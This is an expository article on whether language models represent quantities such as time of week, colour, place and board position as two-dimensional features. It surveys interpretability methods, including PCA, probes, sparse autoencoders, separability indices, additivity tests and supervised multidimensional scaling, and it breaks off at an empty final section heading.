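# Two-dimensional representations in language model activations: time of week, colour, maps and board games

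## What is a two-dimensional representation in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Internally it works on long lists of numbers. When researchers sort these lists by what the text was about, they often find recognisable shapes. For example, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve, and the days of the week lie around a ring. A two-dimensional representation is a shape of this sort where locating a point takes two numbers. Many everyday quantities also take two numbers to specify, such as a place (latitude and longitude), a square on a chessboard (row and column), a moment in the week (day and hour), or a colour of fixed lightness (hue and saturation).

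Researchers disagree about whether such a shape is one feature or two. A model could represent latitude and longitude as a single feature with two coordinates, or as two unrelated one-dimensional features that look like a map only because someone plotted one against the other. The answer affects how to decompose a model, since the most common tools look for one-dimensional features. Papers also use "two-dimensional" in more than one sense, often without saying so, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing which sense is meant.

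### Activations and features

A language model given the sentence "The meeting is on Tuesday" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still often used in this research, each activation has 768 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 axes.

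Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it. Partway through the layers, the vector at "Tuesday" may therefore represent much more than the word's identity, for instance that a meeting falls on that day.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token names a weekday". In the simplest account, a feature is one-dimensional, meaning it has a single direction in activation space, and the activation's length along that direction gives the feature's strength. The activation at "Tuesday" would have a large component along the weekday direction, while the activation at "meeting" would have almost none.

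The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally represent things this way. It has roots in 2013 work on word vectors, in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equalled the step from "man" to "woman", as though the space contained a direction for gender. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularised the hypothesis in its present form in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

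The phrase covers two claims. The first is that every feature is a line. The second is that an activation is a sum of features, each scaled by its strength, with only a few present at a time. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) disputed only the first claim. A ring of weekdays, for example, is evidence against the first claim but is consistent with the second. Chris Olah, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), then conceded that Anthropic's own definition had conflated the two. He thought the second claim mattered far more, because most existing methods can adapt if some features have several dimensions, but if features are not additive, it is "back to the drawing board".

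Many researchers rely on a weaker version, which says that only some features are lines. Lee and colleagues object that this version can't be refuted, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the "some". They ask researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. Claims about two-dimensional structures should be equally specific, because a pair of coordinates that forms a clean surface in one layer of one model may not do so in another layer or model.

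The additive claim raises a problem because a space with 768 axes has only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of human text presumably needs far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network fits in these features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, and the resulting interference stays small because few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical framework in which the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. On this view, the weekday part of the activation at "Tuesday" is added to many other parts, and no single one of the 768 numbers need mean anything by itself.

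### Tools for looking inside

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a set of activations, such as those at weekday names in a few thousand sentences, and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers can then plot two or three of these components. PCA needs no labels, but it ranks directions by variation, so the most interesting structure may not appear in the first components. In the weekday activations that Engels and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, the ring is clearest in the second and third components because the first tracks intensity.

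To train a linear probe, a researcher labels each activation with the right answer and uses regression to find the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that best predicts the label. A probe for a ring has two outputs, one trained to predict the cosine of the day's angle on the ring and the other its sine.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels either. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the space has axes, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Ideally, one entry in the dictionary responds to weekday names and another to meetings. An SAE handles curved shapes less well, because the dictionary tends to break them into short pieces. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes a curve on which words are arranged by how they rhyme. The dictionary entries that cover it have labels such as words beginning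 with "Port" and names beginning with "Sor-", and nobody reading these labels one by one would guess that they had to do with rhyme.

Steering means changing an activation while the model is running and observing the effect on the output. For example, one could shift the activation at "Tuesday" towards the typical activation at "Friday" and see whether the model now gives Saturday as the following day. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the bridge began to appear in the model's answers. However, adding a fixed vector moves the activation in a straight line, which takes it off the curve when the representation is curved. Goodfire shows the effect of this in a small network that predicts images of a car in a valley. Moving the activation along the curve of car positions made the car travel smoothly up and down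 the slope. Moving it straight from one position to another produced garbled images on the way, and on some paths the car jumped to an unrelated spot.

### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

Neuroscientists encountered the ambiguity of "two-dimensional" before interpretability researchers did. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) complained that studies of brain recordings relied on different notions of dimension, and distinguished intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension. Both describe a manifold, which here means a curve or surface, possibly bent, on which the activations for one concept lie. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that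 contains it.

For a flat ring the two numbers differ. Number the weekdays *d* = 0 to 6 and place each at the point

(cos 2π*d*/7, sin 2π*d*/7).

The weekday circle represents one variable with two coordinates, so its intrinsic dimension is 1 and its embedding dimension is 2. Engels and colleagues call it a two-dimensional feature because they define a feature's dimension by the space its values occupy. That usage is consistent, but the circle does not have two independent coordinates as a map does, because the angle alone determines each position on it.

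Giving a ring an embedding dimension of 2 is an idealisation, because it assumes the ring is flat. A ring that bends out of its plane still has intrinsic dimension 1 but needs three or more dimensions to hold it. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral 7B's weekday and month rings in three principal components and found that both bend into the third. With real data, the embedding dimension also depends on a cut-off, because researchers usually count the principal components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common choice.

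Counting a feature's magnitude can add one more dimension. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, notes that every feature also has a magnitude dimension. A weekday can register strongly or faintly in an activation, so each point on the ring lies on a ray that starts at zero. Shrinking and stretching the whole ring sweeps out a surface, which is a disc, or a cone if the ring's centre is not at zero. The weekday ring could therefore be counted as two-dimensional, with one coordinate for day and one for intensity. But intensity carries no information about which day it is. Gurnee and colleagues use both "one-dimensional 'feature manifold'" and "multidimensional feature" for the curve they found, so the adjective alone does little to show which dimensions are being counted. A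 fair comparison between weekdays and places leaves magnitude out and counts only the coordinates of the quantity itself.

On that count, the common shapes in their simplest, unwarped form have the following dimensions.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension | A quantity that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | Year |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | Weekday, or hue alone |
| Flat grid | 2 | 2 | Row and column on a board |
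| Disc | 2 | 2 | Hue and saturation |
| Surface of a cylinder | 2 | 3 | Hue and lightness, at one level of saturation |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 | 3 | Latitude and longitude over the whole Earth |
| Torus | 2 | 4 | Weekday and hour of the day, each as its own cycle |

A torus fits into three dimensions as the surface of a doughnut, but this distorts distances. The circles round the outside of a doughnut are longer than those round the hole, so a step of one day would cover more distance at some hours than at others. Giving each cycle its own plane avoids the distortion and uses four dimensions, with the point for angles *a* and *b* at (cos *a*, sin *a*, cos *b*, sin *b*). This torus is easy to miss because no three-dimensional plot can show it without distortion.

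The last column lists candidate shapes rather than findings, and more than one shape can usually be matched to a quantity. For example, someone who thinks of the week as a single run of 168 hours would expect a circle where the table has a torus. A full description of colour needs three coordinates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) lists a cylinder as one possible model of colour, but this is a solid cylinder, with hue as the angle around the axis and two further coordinates, not just the surface. The seven weekdays and the squares of a board are strictly separate points, so drawing a curve or a sheet through them assumes that the positions in between would also mean something.

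A flat grid, cylinder or torus doesn't show whether a model represents two variables as a single feature, because adding two separate features can produce any of these shapes. Two lines produce a flat grid, a circle and a line produce a cylinder, and two circles produce a torus. A sphere is stronger evidence of a single feature, because the distance between two meridians depends on the latitude, and no sum of a latitude part and a longitude part can reproduce that. Engels and colleagues proposed a formal test for whether a feature is a single one, based on statistics rather than the look of the plot.

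### Decodable, laid out, used

A claim that a model "represents" a quantity can rest on very different kinds of evidence. The quantity is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is laid out if the activations, sorted by the quantity, form a recognisable shape. It is used if changing the part of the activation that encodes it changes the model's output in the corresponding way. Lee and colleagues draw a similar distinction between forming a representation and using it, and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

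Being able to decode a variable from a model's activations is weak evidence about the shape of its representation. If one probe recovers latitude and another longitude, plotting their outputs against each other produces a map whatever shape the activations form, because the person plotting has supplied the axes. The line-breaking study shows that a good probe can mislead even with a single variable. To break lines in the right place, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters have gone by since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for this count after the first layer and obtained an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect prediction. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, they found a twisting curve, not a straight line, and it needed six components to capture 95% of the variance. The probe can still predict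 the count because it needs only one direction in which the curve advances steadily, just as height alone is enough to work out how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase. It doesn't detect what the curve does in the other directions.

They then tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Deleting it made the model's predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, only in those six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line. Few claims about two-dimensional structures are supported by all these kinds of evidence.

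A feature can also be decodable at a layer where steering it has no effect. Modell fitted a curve for the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, then steered along it to make the model give a different year. The year became easier to decode through the first half of the network's 32 layers and stayed about as decodable after that. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Perhaps the model had by then copied the year to a later token, so changing the original no longer affected the output.

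A clean shape doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, either. GPT-2 has the weekday ring, but when Engels and colleagues gave it 49 sums of the form "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 right, close to the 7 or so expected from guessing among the seven days. The ring evidently doesn't enable GPT-2 to do arithmetic with days, though the model may well use it for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next.

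## When do two coordinates form one feature rather than two?

A criterion for telling one two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones can be based on how often different values occur together, how the average activations are arranged relative to one another, or what later layers do with the coordinates. These criteria give opposite answers for some very simple shapes.

### Independence

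Engels and colleagues define a *d*-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a point in *d*-dimensional space to every input in some set. The weekday feature, for example, assigns a point near the ring to every token that names a day. Some inputs occur more often than others, so the feature's points have a probability distribution. Whether the feature is reducible depends only on that distribution.

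To check, shift and rotate the cloud of points in any way, then divide its coordinates into two groups, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The feature is reducible if some rotation and division satisfies either of these equations:

- separable: *p*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = *p*(*y*₁) *p*(*y*₂)
- mixture: *p*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = *w* *p*(*y*₁) δ(*y*₂) + (1 − *w*) *q*(*y*₁, *y*₂), with 0 < *w* < 1

In the separable case, knowing one part reveals nothing about the other. Engels and colleagues intend this condition to cover properties that often occur together but don't describe the same thing, such as the latitude and longitude of a place. In a mixture, *y*₂ is exactly zero for a fraction *w* of the inputs (δ denotes a distribution with all its probability at zero), and *q* covers the rest without overlap. Their example is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis and only one axis is non-zero at a time.

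Real activations don't satisfy either equation exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two graded scores. The separability index is

*S* = min *I*(*y*₁; *y*₂),

where the minimum runs over all rotations and *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. It is zero only if the parts are independent. For a flat cloud they try 1,000 angles and estimate *I* at each one by counting points in a 40 × 40 grid. A low *S* means that the cloud nearly separates.

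The ε-mixture index is

*M*ε = max P( |*v*·*x* + *c*| < ε √E[(*v*·*x* + *c*)²] ),

where *x* is a point of the cloud and the maximum runs over all *v* and *c*, which in a flat cloud pick out a line. The index is the largest share of the points that a thin band around one line can hold. With ε = 0.1, the value they use for the weekday ring, the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A high value suggests that part of the cloud is really a lower-dimensional feature.

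If points fill a disc of radius 1 evenly, as colours arranged by hue and saturation might, their horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, because points high on the right are as common as points low on the right. But the coordinates are still dependent. When the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical one can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but when the horizontal coordinate is 0.9, the vertical one must be within √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, of zero. Rotating the disc leaves it unchanged, so no choice of axes removes the dependence, and the disc is irreducible.

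A uniform disc is only narrowly irreducible. If its radius is 1, each coordinate alone has an entropy of ln π − ½ nats and the pair has ln π, so the mutual information is ln π − 1 nats, or about 0.21 bits. Engels and colleagues describe 0.37 bits as a medium value for one of their synthetic clouds, and for two others they treat anything under 0.5 bits as small and a sign of separability. By that standard, a disc would probably be taken for two features. Seven equally common points around a ring have an *S* of about 1.95 bits, more than nine times the disc's value.

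The index therefore favours hollow shapes over filled ones. The features that Engels and colleagues single out as interpretable, for days, months and years, are all roughly circular, and they say it is unclear why they didn't find more. The index's low rating of discs may be part of the reason. The mixture index counts slightly against hollow shapes, since a line through two of the seven days can hold 2/7 of the points, about 29%. Engels and colleagues note that activations between the days would lower this figure.

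A round Gaussian cloud, which is dense in the middle and thins out in a bell curve, is reducible even though it looks like a disc with a blurred edge. Its coordinates along any two perpendicular axes are independent, which is true of no other round cloud. Since every pair of perpendicular axes works equally well, the definition implies that there are two features but doesn't determine which two.

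A torus for two variables that vary independently, as a day and an hour can, is also reducible. It splits into the two planes described earlier, each of which contains one ring.

All these results depend on the inputs as well as the model. Suppose a model places every colour on a disc, with hue as the angle and saturation as the distance from the centre. With the same weights, colour is irreducible if the texts cover the disc evenly, but *S* is close to zero if muted colours dominate and vivid ones thin out in a bell curve, because the activations then form a nearly round Gaussian cloud. Similarly, the torus stops being separable if the texts mention Saturday evenings more often, and Tuesday evenings less often, than they would if day and time of day were independent.

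Even latitude and longitude may not count as two features on real inputs, because towns aren't spread independently over the two. Nearly all towns around 55° south are at the tip of South America, so that latitude almost fixes the longitude. By the strict definition, a faithful map of real towns would count as one feature, more because of where the continents are than because of how language models represent places.

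The definition can also count two unrelated quantities as one feature, because it allows rotations but not shears. If each quantity is spread evenly over a range and their directions are 60° apart, the points fill a parallelogram that isn't a rectangle, and no rotation can separate it into independent coordinates. The effect is probably small in practice, because superposition should keep most unrelated directions much closer to perpendicular.

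### Additivity

The analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for tables with two factors, suggests a test that depends less on how often each combination occurs. Suppose a researcher collects equally many sentences for each combination of 7 days and 24 hours and averages the activations within each of the 168 combinations. The average for day *a* and hour *b* always splits exactly into four vectors:

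*x̄*(*a*, *b*) = *m* + *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) + *h*(*a*, *b*)

Here *m* is the mean of all 168 averages. The day term *f*(*a*) is the mean for day *a* over all hours, minus *m*, and the hour term *g*(*b*) is the mean for hour *b* over all days, minus *m*. The interaction *h*(*a*, *b*) is whatever remains. If it is zero everywhere, the model has an additive code for the two variables, and going from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. adds the same vector on every day of the week.

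Along each axis of activation space, the 168 averages have 167 degrees of freedom once *m* is known. The day accounts for 6, because the seven day terms must sum to zero, and the hour accounts for 23 for the same reason. The interaction accounts for the other 6 × 23 = 138. An *A* by *B* table has (*A* − 1) + (*B* − 1) + (*A* − 1)(*B* − 1) degrees of freedom in total, which is 7 + 7 + 49 for the squares of a chessboard.

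Noise alone can produce a large interaction because the interaction has so many degrees of freedom. If the 168 averages were random, *h* would account for about 138/167 of the variation between them, or 83%. Averages over a few sentences always contain some noise, so a raw *h* is never quite zero. One remedy is to compute *h* separately on two halves of the sentences and count only what the halves share.

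The next table gives the share of the variation that *h* accounts for in some idealised, noise-free arrangements where every combination is equally common, and whether each arrangement is reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition.

| Arrangement | Reducible? | Share due to interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 8 × 8 grid, row by column | Yes, separable | 0% |
| Torus, day ring and hour ring | Yes, separable | 0% |
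| One circle of 168 hours, day by hour | No | 6.5% |
| Disc, hue by saturation | No | 25% |
| 168 perpendicular detectors, one for each day and hour | Yes, mixture | 83% |

An interaction of zero shows that the two variables contribute separately to the activation, but not that the model uses them separately. A flat map, for example, is additive even if every later computation in the model uses both coordinates together.

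A small interaction can be even more misleading. If a model represented the week as a single circle of 168 hours, there would be only one variable, with "day" giving the coarse position and "hour" the fine position. Yet *h* would account for only 6.5% of the variation and the day for the other 93.5%, because most of the distance between two random moments in the week comes from the day. The hour's own share is more informative. It is exactly zero on this circle, because moving from morning to evening shifts the activation one way on Monday and almost the opposite way on Thursday, and the shifts cancel over the seven days. In a torus, the hour's own share is above zero and *h* accounts for none of the variation.

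Whether an interaction appears also depends on the choice of variables. On a disc, the effect of a change in saturation depends on the hue, because each hue has its own radius along which the point moves. If saturation is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the interaction *h* accounts for a quarter of the variation. If we describe the same disc by horizontal and vertical position, *h* vanishes, because position on a flat surface is the sum of the two. Finding an interaction therefore shows that hue and saturation don't add, but some other pair of variables might.

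A very large interaction is not good evidence for a surface either. The last row of the table is a lookup table, with one detector for Monday at 9 a.m., another for Monday at 10 a.m., and so on. Its interaction is 83%, the same as for pure noise, although the 168 detectors are one-dimensional features that never occur together. A model could also combine an additive code with a few extra detectors for pairs that matter in text, such as Friday evening. Telling a surface from a set of detectors requires comparing *h* at neighbouring times. On a smooth surface, *h* for Tuesday at 9 a.m. resembles *h* for Tuesday at 10 a.m. more than *h* for Tuesday at midnight, while in a lookup table it resembles both equally.

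### Joint use

Independence and additivity describe the activations but not how the model uses them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling their definitions "purely statistical and not intervention based". In an appendix, they give an alternative definition based on interventions, which uses a set of prompts and a way of scoring the output, such as which day the model ranks highest. A subspace counts as a representation space if replacing an activation's component in that subspace with the component from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer.

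That space is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular subspaces, each itself a representation space, that later layers can process separately. The test is to run the remaining layers once on each part alone and add the two outputs. The sum must match the output from running the layers on both parts together. Engels and colleagues didn't adopt this as their main definition because it needs a specific set of prompts, which rules out searching a model for features without knowing in advance what to look for.

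A more basic problem is that some tasks require the model to combine two quantities however it stores them. To work out how many hours remain until Friday noon, a model needs both the day and the hour, and adding up two separate outputs would fail even if each quantity had its own unrelated direction. Conversely, a model might use latitude alone to decide whether a city is north of the equator, even if it stores location as a two-dimensional map. A single task is therefore weak evidence. It would be more convincing if the model used the coordinates together on many different tasks, including some that need only one.

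A simpler functional test is to change one coordinate and see whether the other stays the same. In an additive code for day and hour, adding *g*(5 p.m.) − *g*(9 a.m.) should move the time forward by eight hours on any day without changing the day. No fixed vector does this on a single circle of 168 hours. The vector that moves Monday 9 a.m. to Monday 5 p.m. would move Friday 5 a.m., on the opposite side of the circle, back to Thursday 9 p.m. Steering should therefore give quite different results in the two arrangements, even though their interactions differ by only a few per cent.

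The closest thing to such a test on a real model used the weekday ring, whose two coordinates are a cosine and a sine. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B the weekday sums that GPT-2 had failed at. They replaced the ring component of the activation at the day's name with the point for a different day, and set everything outside the ring to its average over all prompts so that no other copy of the day could affect the answer. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

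They then moved the layer 5 activation in Mistral 7B to points where no real weekday lies, using a grid of 100 angles and radii from 0 to twice the ring's radius. They concluded that the model uses the angle to identify the day. The angle depends on both coordinates, so the model seems to use them jointly.

But a set of one-dimensional readouts would produce the same pattern. Suppose later layers measure the activation's component along seven directions in the plane, one for each day, and choose the day with the largest reading. The reading for a day at angle θ′ is *r* cos(θ − θ′), where *r* and θ are the activation's radius and angle, so the choice depends only on θ. The seven readings can't vary independently, because the plane has only two degrees of freedom, so any change to Tuesday's reading alters most of the others.

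This matters for the view that features are linear directions, each with a specific function in the model. Lewis Smith (2024) calls such directions "atoms" in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In a comment on the post, he adds that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of atoms would be evidence against the hypothesis, and that people often defend the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer. The weekday ring fits neither side well, because the way the model reads it can be expressed in terms of directions, but this gives seven functions for two dimensions.

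### Spaces or atoms

In his Anthropic note, Chris Olah thinks that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a set of one-dimensional ones. Each ray through a point on the ring has a constant meaning, so it is in effect a one-dimensional feature for one value, and the multidimensional feature is "something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features". The choice between the two descriptions is partly a matter of which is more natural, and Olah thinks continuity favours the multidimensional one. For example, if the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, the model has meaningful positions between the days, which seven separate day detectors would not require.

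Olah also asks whether a manifold has a privileged basis, meaning a set of one-dimensional features that describes it more naturally than the alternatives. This question is especially useful for flat surfaces, where additivity doesn't distinguish one feature from two. If a model's map of places has a north–south axis and an east–west axis that other parts of the model consistently use, there is a case for two features. Splitting the map into latitude and longitude is a human convention if every direction on it serves equally well. Testing for independence can't answer this question, because the round Gaussian cloud is separable however the axes are rotated.

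Modell and colleagues define a feature from the concept rather than from the activations. A feature is a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. An atomic feature, such as the presence of the Eiffel Tower, has a single value. The hours of the day form a circle, with distance measured along the arc, and other features may have several dimensions. Each value is represented by a direction in activation space, and a separate scaling factor gives the feature's strength. Their basic hypothesis is that the correspondence between values and directions is one-to-one and continuous. The representation manifold is the set of all directions that represent the feature's values.

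If the hypothesis holds and the feature's set of values is closed and bounded, the manifold has the same topology as the feature. An interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop, though either may bend. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending lets a later layer read more functions of the feature's value *z* with a weighted sum. A simple arc is enough to read *z* itself, but reading any polynomial in *z* up to order *p* requires a curve that winds through *p* + 2 dimensions.

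A further hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the two directions is some function *g* of the squared distance between the values, and falls as the distance grows. If so, it can be proved that path lengths on the manifold equal path lengths in the feature, up to the constant factor √(−2*g*′(0)). Distances measured along the manifold should therefore reveal the shape of the concept.

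The definition allows a feature to be a pair, since a weekday and an hour together form a metric space just as each does separately. The theory becomes informative once someone proposes a particular distance. For example, 11 p.m. on Tuesday and 1 a.m. on Wednesday are two hours apart on a single weekly circle, but on a torus the distance is two hours around the hour ring plus a full step around the day ring. Measured path lengths could distinguish these proposals without a search over rotations.

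The weakness is that the researcher chooses the distance. Modell and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century, and first defined distance as the difference between years. The years fell in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than this definition predicted. They then replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released the model, and the correlation between path lengths rose to 0.99. The adjustment is plausible, since people write more about recent years. With two variables, researchers would have many more adjustments to choose from, so a good fit found after the fact would be weaker evidence.

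Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite starting point, that every representation is a sum *Az*. The columns of the matrix *A* are fixed directions, and *z* lists how strongly each feature is active, with at most *K* active at once. They also assume that one can recover *z* from *Az*. They prove that, under these assumptions and with varied enough inputs, the list of features is essentially unique. No other list can describe the same representations exactly with fewer active features per input, and a shorter list would need at least 2*K* active features for some inputs. They call these features atomic.

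On this account, a ring or a surface needs no multidimensional feature. A model could have twelve detectors, one for each month, with perpendicular directions. If the last days of each month also slightly activate the next month's detector, the activations over a year will trace a closed loop through twelve dimensions, which PCA will show as a ring. The circle comes entirely from which features are active together, because perpendicular directions have no inherent order. Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds of this kind are compatible with atomic features, and they recover loops for dates and colours from small sets of sparse-autoencoder features, using only how active each feature was, not its direction.

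The loops don't establish which of the two accounts is correct. An SAE can only describe a curve with one-dimensional entries, even if the model processes the curve as a single object. Modell and colleagues conjecture that an SAE trained on a manifold will learn a series of directions that trace it, which would also produce overlapping entries whose activations form a loop. Peng and colleagues also chose the features for their plots by exploratory inspection.

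Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem is also hard to apply to the very features that would make up a manifold, because it requires inputs that activate every combination of *K* features, in sufficiently varied proportions. This condition may be reasonable for the two text-embedding models they studied, which turn an entire text into one vector, since a whole text can mention both January and July. It is much less reasonable for the activation at a single token that names one date, where January and July should never be active together. Peng and colleagues name testing on residual streams as a natural next step.

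The theory predicts that, if atomic features exist, a larger SAE should keep most of the features that a smaller one found and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of directions also matched across SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15% for PCA. This is good evidence that SAE features are more stable than many researchers had thought.

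It is weaker evidence that the features are one-dimensional. Peng and colleagues count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45°. Suppose a model had a two-dimensional feature with no preferred axes, and each of two SAEs covered its plane with four evenly spaced directions, starting from an arbitrary angle. Every direction in one SAE would be within 45° of a direction in the other, so all four would match.

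The two accounts differ more clearly on what happens to a single ring as the SAE grows. If the ring is one continuous feature, a larger dictionary can always divide it more finely, so the twelve entries for months might become twenty-four. If the months are atomic, the number of entries should stop growing. Peng and colleagues found that broad features that split at intermediate sizes can return in larger SAEs, as their theory predicts, but they took the date features only from the largest SAE. Repeating the count at several sizes, with the number of active features set high enough at each, would test the atomic account on a structure both sides agree exists.

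## How are two-dimensional structures found and checked?

Some methods start from labels, such as the day and hour in each prompt, and look for a matching shape in the activations, so they can only find structures that a researcher thought to look for. Other methods use the activations alone to find groups of related directions, but they often return fragments of a shape. Both can also produce a convincing surface that isn't in the model.

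### Averages and probes

To look for a surface of days and hours, a researcher could write prompts like "It is 9 a.m. on Tuesday" for all 168 combinations of day and hour, ideally in several wordings. The researcher would then record the activation at the last token in one layer, average it across wordings for each combination, and apply PCA to the averages.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used about 900 template prompts containing a colour code and about 4,000 containing a pair of geographical coordinates. They describe the colours as lying on a paraboloid (a bowl shape) and the locations as forming a tree. For colours, days and three other quantities, they also steered the model in small steps from one average activation to the next, and its output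 probabilities changed smoothly.

If the prompts also varied in who was speaking and what they were doing, the first components might reflect those differences instead. A strict template avoids this problem but creates others, discussed below.

A linear probe can find a quantity even when that quantity accounts for little of the variation in the activations, but the line-breaking study showed that the probe doesn't reveal the shape of the representation. The probe's score has to come from places or dates that the regression never used, not just from new sentences about the ones it did use. Otherwise a probe with thousands of weights could memorise where each item belongs.

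### Comparing candidate shapes

A probe for a circle and a probe for a line have different targets, so their scores are hard to compare. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, put the candidates on a common scale. Their method, SMDS for short, starts from a function *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) that gives the distance between two labels on a candidate shape. For a straight line this is |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|. For a circle, with labels running from 0 to 1 over a full turn, it is the length of the chord between the two points:

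*d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|.

The aim is to find a linear map *W*, from activation space to a few dimensions, that reproduces these distances. It should minimise the following sum over all pairs of activations:

Σ ( ‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖² − *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)² )²

Minimising this sum directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues solve an easier problem. They first turn the distances into coordinates, which amounts to drawing the ideal shape, and then use regression to predict those coordinates from the activations. SMDS is therefore a linear probe whose targets are positions on a candidate shape. Its score is the stress on held-out prompts, where 0 is a perfect fit:

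*S* = Σ ( ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *Wx*ⱼ‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ )² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ²

The main experiments compared seven candidate structures, including lines, arcs, circles and separate clusters, in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people and asked a question about them, such as who took a bus first. For calendar dates in Llama 3.1 8B, the circle had a stress of about 0.11, compared with 0.13 for a semicircle and 0.18 for a straight line.

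Such small gaps were common. After repeated cross-validation, the best candidate for most tasks was statistically tied with the next one to three. Tiblias and colleagues broke the ties by resampling the data 500 times, but resampling the same prompts more often makes a small difference look more certain without adding evidence about the model. They suggest that models may keep several valid representations of one quantity. A single curve could also explain the ties. A curve that winds through many dimensions can look like a line from one direction and an arc from another, and SMDS searches for the view that best matches each candidate.

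Some labels can't be used to distinguish the shapes. When the label was whether a date falls in a warm or a cold month, six of the seven candidate shapes had exactly the same stress, because two points fit almost any shape.

Stress also has a different baseline for each shape. A projection that placed every pair of points the same distance apart, whatever their labels, could still reach a stress of 0.19 for a circle but no better than 0.33 for a line, because distances between random points vary less on a circle. Shuffling the labels and running the method again corrects for this, and Tiblias and colleagues did so for the winning shape on each task. For dates in Llama 3.2 3B, stress rose from 0.15 to 0.37, which is good evidence of a real structure. For times of day in Qwen2.5-3B, it rose only from 0.35 to 0.38, so the winning shape was barely better than chance. Shuffling the labels for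 every candidate shape, not just the winner, would make the comparison fairer.

They also tested whether the model uses the directions that SMDS finds. Adding random noise to as few as two of these dimensions in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B lowered the model's accuracy. The same noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least 100 dimensions. This shows that the directions matter for the task, but not that the shape of the activations along them matters.

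In one experiment, each prompt had two labels, a starting date and a duration. For example, a workshop begins on 11 January and lasts one day. A flat plane fitted the pair with a stress of 0.11 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.63 after shuffling. The target was a flat grid, which two unrelated directions would fit equally well, though Tiblias and colleagues call the result a multidimensional manifold.

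SMDS could address the question more directly by comparing candidate layouts that differ on it. For day and hour, one candidate could be a single circle of 168 hours and another a torus, where the squared distance is the sum of the squared distances around the two rings. The torus has an extra adjustable number, the relative size of the rings, so it would need to fit better than the circle on day-hour combinations not used to set that number. Tiblias and colleagues made a similar comparison of flat, cylindrical and spherical layouts for cities.

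### Learning the shape

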